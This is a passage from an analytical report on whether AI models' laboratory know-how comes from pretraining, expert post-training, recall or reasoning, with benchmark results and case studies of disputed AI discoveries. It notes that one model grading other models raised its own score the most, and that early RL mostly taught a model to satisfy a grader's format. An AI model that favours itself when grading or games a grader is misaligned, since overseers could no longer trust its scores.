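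Some of the purchased material may also contain nothing new, because contractors can copy answers from existing language models. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone can be sure that contractors aren't just using language models, and Mercor told Mint that it had caught some doing so.

Outsiders can see very little of the rest. Suppliers often don't know how developers use what they sell, and developers build some tasks themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. There are no public figures on how many commissioned tasks concern laboratory work, or how closely they resemble the questions in the VCT.

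### Written answers and scored attempts

One way a developer can use an expert's work is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict a written answer, just as it learned to predict text in pretraining. If a biologist writes that a student whose gel has an empty lane should dilute her leaf DNA because leaf extracts block the enzyme, training makes the model more likely to give that answer. The model can learn this fact even if it appeared nowhere in the pretraining corpus.

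For RL, the biologist might instead write a rubric that gives one point for noticing that the positive control worked, one for suspecting the leaf extract and one for recommending dilution. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this method in which a second, smaller model checks whether an attempt meets each rubric item, and the reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct.

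A score carries much less information than a written answer. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is about 0.14 bits when p is 2%. If the model never recommends dilution, no attempt earns the point and training has nothing to strengthen. At a success rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only 15% of the time, while a group of 128 does 92% of the time. This is why several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks the model already solves 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. RL is therefore a poor way to teach a fact that the model has never encountered.

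Later training on scientific material could improve a model's answers for different reasons. It could add facts, such as a private trick for handling a difficult plant. It could make the model better at recalling facts it had already learned in pretraining. Or it could teach a way of working through problems, such as checking the control before blaming the sample. Any of these would raise a test score, but the later material would be the source of the knowledge only if it added facts.

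In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers trained a small model on about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using rubrics that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini had written. These rubrics cannot contain know-how that those two models lacked. By contrast, *ScienceBuddy* (2026) describes a system that derives its tasks and rubrics from scientists' work with an AI assistant. If a scientist rejects a suggestion and types the reason, that reason could become a grading criterion, even though nobody would have published it. The system does not assume that the scientist was right.

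Other training seems aimed mainly at working methods. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes RL on 242 research replication tasks, with an hour for each attempt. These tasks are too few to cover much of science, so any benefit on other research would have to come mostly from better working habits.

### SciReas and KRUX

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model knows from how well it reasons. They built a test called SciReas from ten existing science benchmarks, keeping 15,567 questions of types that require both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. A harder subset, SciReas-Pro, contains 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort but right at high effort.

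The researchers fine-tuned several versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One version of each model trained on about 462,000 solutions to competition-level mathematics problems, which developed long reasoning without adding scientific knowledge. Another trained on about 512,000 solutions to questions on a wide range of scientific subjects from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A third trained on both sets.

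| Worked solutions used in training | Qwen, SciReas | Qwen, SciReas-Pro | Llama, SciReas | Llama, SciReas-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.07 | 13.97 | 31.25 | 11.67 |
| Science | 40.47 | 16.11 | 35.28 | 14.29 |
| Mathematics | 41.99 | 18.17 | 35.49 | 16.98 |
| Both | 42.84 | 21.11 | 38.55 | 16.51 |

Training on mathematics improved Qwen's science scores slightly more than training on science did, and for Llama the two gains were almost equal on the full test. So when a developer trains a model on scientific problems and its science scores rise, much of the gain may come from practice in working through problems, and would have appeared without the scientific material.

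Scientific content may still be useful. Mathematical practice had an advantage on SciReas because many of its questions involve calculation, and Li and colleagues found that extra thinking helps most on those. Training on science did better than training on mathematics on two of the component tests. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the version of Qwen trained on science scored 41.63% and the one trained on mathematics 39.47%. On a selection from LabBench, which covers biology research tasks, science training did better for both models, but neither kind of training alone raised Qwen above its original 32.38%.

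A more basic limit is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote both sets of solutions. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of practice material from the same model and cannot show what answers written by experienced bench scientists would add.

Li and colleagues then used a method called KRUX to measure how much missing knowledge held the models back. They had DeepSeek-R1 work on a question and extracted the general facts it used in its thinking, which they call "knowledge ingredients". An ingredient has to make sense on its own, without referring to the question or giving away the answer. For the student's problem, "plant extracts can contain substances that block the PCR enzyme" would qualify, but "her leaf sample is blocking the reaction" would not. The researchers then put these ingredients into a weaker model's prompt and asked it the same question.

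With DeepSeek-R1's ingredients, Qwen's score rose from 35.27% to 47.19% on GPQA and from 32.38% to 41.40% on the LabBench questions. Llama's rose from 28.13% to 43.57% and from 33.55% to 42.27%. These ordinary models then beat the versions trained for reasoning by at least 10% in relative terms, and led the best reasoning version by between 4 and 6 percentage points. Ingredients from a model's own thinking made no significant difference, so extra text alone does not explain the gains. The reasoning versions also improved with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients. For example, the version of Qwen trained on both kinds of solution went from 40.81% to 54.46% on GPQA.

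Li and colleagues point out that the small models may have already encoded the facts but failed to retrieve them, so it doesn't follow that the models lacked the facts or that a developer should supply them in training. A short list of relevant facts also narrows what a model has to consider. If a colleague mentions that plant extracts can block the enzyme, the student has nearly solved the problem, even if she heard the same thing in a lecture years ago.

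The researchers extracted facts from the thinking of the Qwen and Llama versions trained on mathematics and turned each fact into a direct question. On the facts from GPQA, the original Qwen answered 72.30% correctly and its mathematics version 73.02%, while the original Llama answered 70.94% correctly and its mathematics version 68.94%. The original models therefore knew these facts about as well as the mathematics versions did. Yet the original Qwen scored 63.66% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, when given facts from the mathematics version's thinking, compared with 59.03% when given facts from its own. So training on mathematics had made Qwen better at recalling the facts needed to solve a problem.

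This is good evidence that later training can improve performance in science without adding scientific facts. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose training material that would not add such facts, so the result is not evidence that later training never does.

### Rewarding a model for remembering

Experiments with RL on factual questions support the same conclusion more directly. In the most telling one, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) trained models on some facts and tested them on others. They took their questions from PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, and counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared together in large text collections.

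They trained on questions that the model got wrong in three tries and whose subject and answer never appeared together. They tested on questions that the model also got wrong, but whose subject and answer often appeared together. The two sets covered different relations, so if one included questions about people's birthplaces, the other did not.

After RL on the rare facts, Qwen3-8B answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 7.05%. Both had started at zero. Scores stayed below 1% after supervised fine-tuning on the same facts. None of the test facts had appeared in this training, so the models had most likely encoded them earlier and been unable to recall them. Luck is not a good explanation for the gains. A model that fails a question three times may get it right on a fourth try, but that should have raised scores just as much after supervised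 fine-tuning.

The improvement came mainly from repeated practice. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer the training questions once and fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, it scored 2.40% on the test. When they repeated the cycle with fresh answers throughout training, it scored 9.62%, statistically indistinguishable from full RL. Even with the repeated cycle or full RL, the model still missed about 90% of the test facts. The word counts are also only a stand-in for what the models had read.

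In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that RL improves recall even when the model answers without reasoning first. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions, rewarding only correct answers, and removed test questions about facts that were also in the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, RL raised Llama's accuracy from 30.15% to 46.39%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 29.45%. Across the three tests where RL helped, the average relative gain was about 27%.

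To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per question. After RL, the models did as well on Natural Questions with one or two tries as the original models had with 16 or 32. With 256 tries, the original models nearly caught up. So RL had mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that they already gave occasionally. Some of those occasional correct answers were probably lucky guesses, given the number of tries. But guessing cannot easily explain why a model would then answer correctly on the first try when the questions were not used in its RL training.

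In the same study, RL produced no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which the three models began at 5.43% or less. The models gave correct answers too rarely for training to have much to reward. But quite hard questions can still be useful. When Yang and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers never appeared in 128 samples from the original model, they still got 83% of the full improvement. A few correct answers turned up during the much larger number of attempts in training, and RL then strengthened them.

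In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) got a similar result with a model that thinks before it answers. RL on trivia questions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on new questions of the same kind from 60.1% to 70.0%. Gains on other question sets were smaller, and on SimpleQA the change was only 0.6 points. After training, the model's thinking often reached the correct answer sooner but did not look consistently better.

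All this suggests that training on scientific tasks could improve a model's advice on subjects the tasks never mention. If a developer rewards a model for solving problems about spinach DNA, the model might also get better at recalling information about failed cell cultures from its earlier training. The later training would then have caused the improvement, while the knowledge came from the general corpus. But these experiments used trivia and similar factual questions, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong for laboratory know-how.

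### GPT-Rosalind and the timing of the gains

Two OpenAI models allow a nearly direct test of this view. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model trained on common biology workflows (Ars Technica, *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM*, 2026). According to the system card for a later version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it further on data "related to beneficial life sciences capability", so comparing the two should show what the additional training contributed. OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-Rosalind improved on wet-lab troubleshooting, among other tasks, and the news site CFOtech US gives one result as 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind and 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

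This comparison doesn't show whether the extra training gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 new knowledge. OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so it may be giving answers that GPT-5.5 could have given but refused to. And the card's description of the training data is too vague to show whether it contained new facts, worked solutions or scored tasks. OpenAI could learn more by taking the questions that only GPT-Rosalind gets right and sampling GPT-5.5 hundreds of times on each, with its refusals switched off. If GPT-5.5 got most of them right at least once, the extra training probably improved recall or working habits. If it almost never produced a right answer, and the answers were hard to guess, new knowledge would be a more plausible explanation.

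The main objection to the later-training explanation is timing. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist in early 2024, before heavy scientific post-training was publicly known. Supporters can reply that developers did not disclose their data then either. Early versions of ChatGPT already depended on thousands of paid workers who wrote and rated answers, according to 凤凰网. Undisclosed expert material is therefore possible, but no public evidence shows that those workers included many experienced virologists. The first models to outperform the experts seem more likely to have gained their know-how from the general corpus.

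The later gains may have a different cause. The best VCT score has risen by about 12 points since 2025, during a period when developers were buying expert material in bulk. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, claims that 18 months of progress at OpenAI came from post-training on a single base model. If that is right, a better pretraining corpus cannot explain that progress. But post-training also includes a lot of mathematics and coding, and Li and colleagues found that mathematics alone can raise science scores. Post-training could therefore have improved the models at virology without teaching them any new facts from virologists.

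## The view that models reason their way to answers

The small models that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics improved at science questions without learning any new science. The improvement probably came partly from a general skill in working through problems. According to the reasoning explanation, this skill is the main source of the leading models' know-how. The skill would let a model give good advice about a plant that no document mentions, if the model knew how PCR works and how to narrow down a fault.

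### What would count as reasoning

In this section, a model reasons its way to an answer if it gets a new case right, its parameters do not already encode the answer, and it uses a procedure that also works on other cases. Some disputes about whether language models really reason are about understanding or consciousness. This narrower definition leaves those questions out because no test score can settle them.

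Suppose another student describes the same gel but is working with soil instead of spinach. Comparing her tube with the positive control still works, so a model that reasons should suspect the soil extract. If her control also shows no band, the same comparison should lead the model to suspect a cause shared by both tubes. A model that had only learned to associate leaves and missing bands with dilution might fail in both cases.

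In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) made this idea measurable. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing which quantity depends on which. To test depth, they gave a model problems with more operations than any it had trained on. To test breadth, they kept the calculation and changed the story, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right, which excludes most lucky guesses.

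In a laboratory, a deeper problem might take three or four experiments, each ruling something out, to find the fault. A broader problem might require the model to apply the logic of controls to a technique where it had never seen anyone use that logic.

Because these researchers wrote all the training data themselves, they knew which answers their models could have stored. Outsiders don't know which answers commercial models could have stored, so the best evidence about those models comes from problems that were new when the models attempted them.

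### How far success on new problems carries over

There are far too many possible experiments for people to have written about them all. A protocol with 20 steps and five ways of doing each step has about 95 trillion versions. Most laboratories probably run a version that nobody has described in full, yet models often give good advice about such protocols. GPT-6 Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols, is one example.

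But a model may not need to reason about trillions of versions. If one of the five ways is right at each step and a single mistake usually causes the failure, there are only 80 mistakes to know about, and a model could have learned them by reading. Reasoning would still help it choose the one that fits the student's gel.

Tests with new puzzles are stronger evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 earned a gold-medal score on the secret problems of the 2026 Linguistics Olympiad. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had solved a longstanding, high-profile mathematics problem, though mathematicians questioned how original the solution was. If nobody had solved the problem before, no document can have contained the full solution, but documents could still have contained most of its parts.

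So the leading models can meet the definition on some tasks. It is less clear that they do so when they give laboratory advice. Unlike a mathematics or linguistics puzzle, the student's gel doesn't contain all the information she needs. She can deduce that her leaf sample either holds too little DNA or holds something that blocks the enzyme. Nobody can deduce from how PCR works which of these is more common in spinach, but an experienced colleague knows it from dozens of failed gels.

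Practice is also easier to provide in mathematics, because a computer can check a numerical answer instantly and a developer can therefore reward a model for millions of attempts. Checking a piece of laboratory advice may take a scientist a week. Success in mathematics therefore shows that models can learn to follow long chains of steps, but it is weaker evidence of how well they judge what is likely to have gone wrong in a real experiment.

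### Adapting real laboratory protocols

The benchmark *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, August 2026) tests deduction and practical judgement together. The researchers, who work at the laboratory software company Benchling, compared 96 published protocols with versions on the company's platform that scientists had adapted for their own work. They drafted 149 questions from the differences, each with a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years of laboratory experience reviewed every question.

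This design has an advantage over asking experts to invent questions, because edited protocols record changes that people made for reasons they might not think to mention in an interview, such as which reagent was in the freezer.

The nine models in the test could search the web and ran at their highest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others between 34.1% and 47.1%. Taking the best of ten attempts at each question raised Opus 5's score to 75.3%, but a scientist would need to recognise the best attempt to benefit.

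Sivakumar and colleagues examined the failures and found that models did comparatively well at working out which conclusions the experimental evidence supports, but did worse when a question depended on what an expert would consider the most likely or the best approach. This pattern fits the reasoning explanation better than the pooling one, because we would expect models that had absorbed the consensus of practitioners to be good at predicting what most practitioners would try. The pooling view can still explain the result if scientists rarely write down how they choose between reasonable options.

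The finding comes from an informal look at failures, and the scoring may exaggerate it. Each scoring rubric is based on what one scientist did. If that scientist had diluted a leaf extract, a model that recommended a purification kit could lose marks even if its advice was equally sensible. This problem is smaller for questions about what a result shows, since those usually have fewer good answers.

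Sivakumar and colleagues did not test human experts on the questions, so we can't tell whether people would show the same gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, graded every answer. When the researchers had Opus 5 regrade the answers to 20 of the questions, it gave all nine models higher marks and raised its own score the most.

### Tracing an answer back to training documents

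In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) searched the pretraining corpus for the source of any general procedures that models apply. The models they studied are old by now, but few studies have traced reasoning back to training documents so directly.

In principle, there is a simple way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer. One could remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Training a large model millions of times is impossible, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, a method from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. It works out how the parameters would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer:

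influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is the document and θ are the model's parameters. L is the model's loss on the document, which training is meant to lower, and the gradient ∇L describes how that loss changes with each parameter. H describes how sharply the loss over the whole corpus curves around the current parameters, and so how strongly the other documents limit changes to them. The function f is the log-probability of the answer.

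Suppose a model has a single parameter, the document's gradient is −2, and the curvature is 4. Giving the document more weight then raises the parameter by 2/4, or 0.5, per unit of weight. If the log-probability of the answer rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter, the document's influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A positive influence means the document made the answer more likely.

For models with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it and ignored some parts of the network. They checked the method on a smaller scale by deleting the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random.

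Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model got 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations. The researchers chose tasks that the models solved at least 80% of the time. They then ranked 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data by their influence on each answer.

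| What the most influential documents contained | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question (top 500 documents) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| The answer to a reasoning question (top 500 documents) | 7.4% of questions | none |
| A method for calculating a slope (top 100 documents) | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

For factual questions, the models relied on documents that stated the answer, sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese. For reasoning questions, they relied on documents that showed how to solve the same kind of problem, often with different numbers. Some of these documents were code for calculating a slope. StackExchange pages appeared among the documents the models relied on most about ten times as often as chance would predict.

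The sample did contain some of the answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the answer to at least one step in a document outside the top 500. The models had apparently been trained on those answers but did not rely on them much.

Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type. A page that helped a model find one slope usually helped it find others, as we would expect if the model had learned a method from it. To check whether surface similarity explained this, Ruis and colleagues tried similar-looking questions that required no calculation, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and individual documents usually had more influence on those answers.

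These results support a position between pure recall and reasoning from first principles, in which models learn procedures from text and then apply them to new cases. Once a model has learned from text how to calculate a slope, it can find the slope between the points in a question even if nobody has written that answer down. Similarly, the student's model might have learned from thousands of accounts of repairing radios, fixing software and growing bacteria that it helps to compare a failed sample with a working control, and then applied that method to spinach. The method would come from many authors, much as the pooling explanation says, but the advice to this student would be new.

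The evidence has gaps. The 5 million documents were only part of the corpus, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that did contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the highest-ranked documents were so clearly relevant. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract one small number from another. In the 35B model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what one might expect. The researchers suggest that this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it. The analysis did not cover the influence of later training.

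The study's main limitation for this report is that calculating a slope is an exact procedure with no exceptions, while troubleshooting depends on facts as well as method. Someone could repeat the study with laboratory questions on a model whose training corpus is available. The results would favour the middle position if the most influential documents were troubleshooting guides for unrelated techniques, and pooling if they were complaints about spinach.

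### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

The leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning on difficult problems, and researchers disagree about what this adds. Some think it teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, while others think it makes the model more likely to use solutions it already produced occasionally.

A higher score on the first try could mean that RL gave the model a new ability or that it made an existing one more reliable. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries (its pass@64). If RL raised its success rate to 50%, the model would look far more capable to anyone who asked once, even though it could already solve the problem. Researchers therefore test for new ability by comparing the models before and after RL over many tries.

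On mathematics, such comparisons have mostly favoured selection. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe an earlier study which found that RL often raised pass@1 but did not increase, and sometimes reduced, the number of problems a model could solve in many tries. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, picked out 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they gave the original model 64 tries at each problem, it solved all 29.

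Some of the apparent improvement may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Du and colleagues examined another small model and found that early RL mainly taught it to present its answers in the format the grader required. They raised the original model's score to about the level of the trained one by strengthening its internal signals associated with formatting. But longer training did produce a real gain, as 2,000 further steps of RL raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when they ignored formatting and counted only correct answers.

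Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a model's text has to change for its accuracy to improve. Their RL-trained model solved 19.3% of 120 competition problems on an average try, and the original model solved 10.0%. They then let the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's next word wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of the text this way raised the original model's accuracy to 18.4%. Changing only the opening word to "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised it from 10.0% to 13.2%.

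This shows that RL changed relatively few decisions, but not that the original model already had the ability, because a few good decisions can make up most of a skill. A weak chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would also play much better, but that wouldn't mean the player was already a grandmaster. In the experiment, substituting the original model's own first choice at the same places helped much less, so what the trained model chose there mattered.

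The evidence suggests that RL can create ability only when the practice problems are hard enough to leave room for improvement, but not so hard that the model never succeeds. In the experiments with generated word problems, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models on problems with two to ten operations. RL on problems of that length made the models more likely to succeed on the first try, but did not increase the share of problems they solved at least once in 128 tries. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, increased that share even for problems with 15 to 20.

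Prior exposure mattered too. RL on a mixture that included a new kind of story had little effect if that kind had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. If it had made up 1%, even with only the simplest problems, RL could extend the models' skill to much harder problems about the same kind of story. If laboratory work is similar, a model would need to have read a little about plant samples before practice could make it good at troubleshooting them. But these models had only 100 million parameters, and the threshold could be quite different in a large one.

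*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that can search for information. Some questions required two searches, with the result of the first determining what to look for in the second. Given 64 tries at each, the original model answered 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model answered 81. On mathematics problems without a search tool, which were not part of the training, both solved 84.

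The difference they interpret as new ability is small. The model answered five questions only with RL and one only without it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Questions that needed two independent searches also showed five gains and one loss, and combining the two sets lowers that probability to about 4%. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because a model trained on written solutions to the same problems answered only 73 of the questions that needed searches in sequence.

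Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by combining RL with worked examples. Since a model cannot learn through RL from a problem it never solves, they had a stronger model write solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of each model's ability, then continued with RL. Over three rounds, this raised the average success rate with 256 tries by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. So the models learned to solve new problems, but part of the new ability came from the stronger model's examples.

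Together, these studies suggest that RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and can extend them when the training problems are of the right difficulty. A mathematician can check 64 proposed answers in an afternoon, but the student in a laboratory can't run 64 experiments to find the one good suggestion. A model that gives her the right advice half the time is far more useful to her than one that gives it one time in 50, even if both are capable of giving it.

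### Two discoveries of disputed originality

A true statement from a model would be strong evidence of reasoning if nobody had written it down before. Companies have claimed several such cases, and two of them show how hard it is to establish what a model could have read.

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents built on its Gemini model. Researchers led by José Penadés at Imperial College London had asked it why one family of mobile DNA elements appears in so many species of bacteria. The system's top suggestion, produced within two days, was that the elements pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts. Penadés's team had already reached the same conclusion after years of experiments but had not yet published it.

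New Scientist later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how these elements take virus tails to spread. At the time, the team thought the elements could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces of the answer had been published, but in different places. The co-scientist therefore seems to have made a real but short inference from material that contained nearly everything it needed. The researchers also helped by choosing a question they knew had an interesting answer.

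In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system with a characteristic pattern of repeated DNA, and biologists have turned it into a gene-editing tool.

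Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes, and about 950 agents worked on it for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the agents collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems and selected around 20 for closer study. One agent noticed regularly spaced repeats beside the gene for one enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the agent's logs show it spotted the repeats by looking directly at the DNA sequence.

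A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation and other material into his private account. He said he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and could not prove that it had.

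Mestre sees two possible explanations. Claude's training data may have included information about his work, so the model might have been recalling an answer it had already encoded. He thinks it more likely that people gave the search more direction and prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the paper's lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein counted four senior molecular biologists and domain experts among the paper's six authors.

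A third possibility is that Claude found the repeats independently. Anyone who looks in the right place in the DNA can see them, so two groups could easily have found them separately. The logs are some evidence for this, but something Claude learned in training could still have made it more likely to look there. A better test would be to run the same search with a model whose training ended before Mestre began sharing his work.

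Even an independent discovery would have drawn heavily on published science. Perfil reports that earlier research had already described the possible enzyme whose genetic neighbourhood the agent examined. Anthropic's announcement notes that CRISPR first attracted attention as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. Any model trained on text about CRISPR could therefore have learned that repeats next to an unfamiliar gene deserve a closer look. Claude may have applied that lesson to sequences that nobody had examined in this way. That would again fit the middle position, in which a model uses a procedure from the literature to reach a new result.

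No one has shown what the system does, either. Anthropic's experiments confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, but did not show that the enzyme is active or that it uses them. Finkelstein said that AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack and less good at imaginative breakthroughs. Much laboratory know-how is about what to do after finding something odd, and searching a database doesn't test that.

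In November 2026, Anthropic reported that bacteria and viruses can make vaults, hollow protein structures that biologists had previously known from animal and plant cells, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Claude had helped search a database of 15 billion proteins for candidates. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Science that the search results were unsurprising because earlier studies had hinted at such proteins in bacteria. He considered the laboratory work the real advance, because seven of the candidates assembled into vault-like particles.

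## Does thinking derive the answer or retrieve it?

Models usually score higher on hard questions when they think before answering, but thinking can help them remember as well as reason. Someone who can't recall a person's name may remember it by going over where they met, without deducing anything. An answer counts as reasoned only if the model's parameters don't already encode it, so the higher scores, which people often take as proof of reasoning, support that conclusion only if the thinking did more than retrieve stored answers.

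Suppose the student's model identifies the enzyme as the problem when it answers immediately, but recommends diluting the DNA after a page of thinking. Its score would rise by the same amount whether it compared the two tubes and deduced that something was wrong with the leaf sample, or wrote a few lines about spinach that led it to recall a remark about leaf extracts it had already encoded.

In two 2026 studies, Google Research tried to tell these possibilities apart for simple facts. Some of the same people worked on both, so the studies are not fully independent.

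### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and cannot retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training text. One such fact is that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

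The researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and having it continue. Chat models sometimes continue a passage with something true but irrelevant, so a second version ended with a question about the fact. A model passed if more than half of its gradable answers to either version were correct. They turned thinking off so that the model couldn't work out the answer in writing.

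The researchers then asked each model four questions about the same fact without the passage. Two followed the order of the text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The researchers counted a fact as known only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly most of the time. Thirteen models answered each question eight times with thinking off and eight times with it on, and another model graded the more than 4 million answers.

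Each fact then falls into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
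| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly 25–33% when they answered without thinking. Small models mostly failed because they had not encoded the facts. The smallest Gemma model, with a billion parameters, had encoded only about 15% of them.

Rare facts were hard to recall even when a model had stored them. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But without thinking, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. This weakens one objection to the pooling explanation, that a model compressing its training data is unlikely to keep a remark few people made. Large models may keep many such remarks but have trouble recalling them. Still,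 even an obscure Wikipedia page probably has copies all over the web, unlike a single forum post about a difficult plant.

### The five profiles and the student's gel

In the student's case, the key fact is that leaf extracts often contain substances that block the PCR enzyme. With direct recall, the model mentions this as soon as she describes her gel. With recall with thinking, it first proposes a problem with the enzyme, then lists what a leaf extract might contain and recalls the fact. In a recall failure, the model could complete the relevant sentence from a kit manual but doesn't mention the fact when the student asks for help. In an encoding failure, it has stored nothing about leaf extracts and doesn't work out the problem. In inference without encoding, the only profile that would count as reasoning, the model has stored nothing about leaf extracts but still concludes from the working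 control that something in her sample is blocking the reaction.

The direction of the question also affects recall. A manual usually goes from cause to effect, saying that leaf extracts block the enzyme and the band fails to appear, but the student knows the effect and wants the cause. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the text, but only 74% when it ran in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder with multiple-choice options, so models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. If the same is true of laboratory facts, a test that offers possible answers will overstate how well a model diagnoses a problem from a student's description alone.

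Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising GPT-5's recall by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and by 12 on direct ones. So thinking could make a model noticeably better at diagnosing failed experiments just by helping it remember causes of failure.

### Evidence that thinking helps with recall

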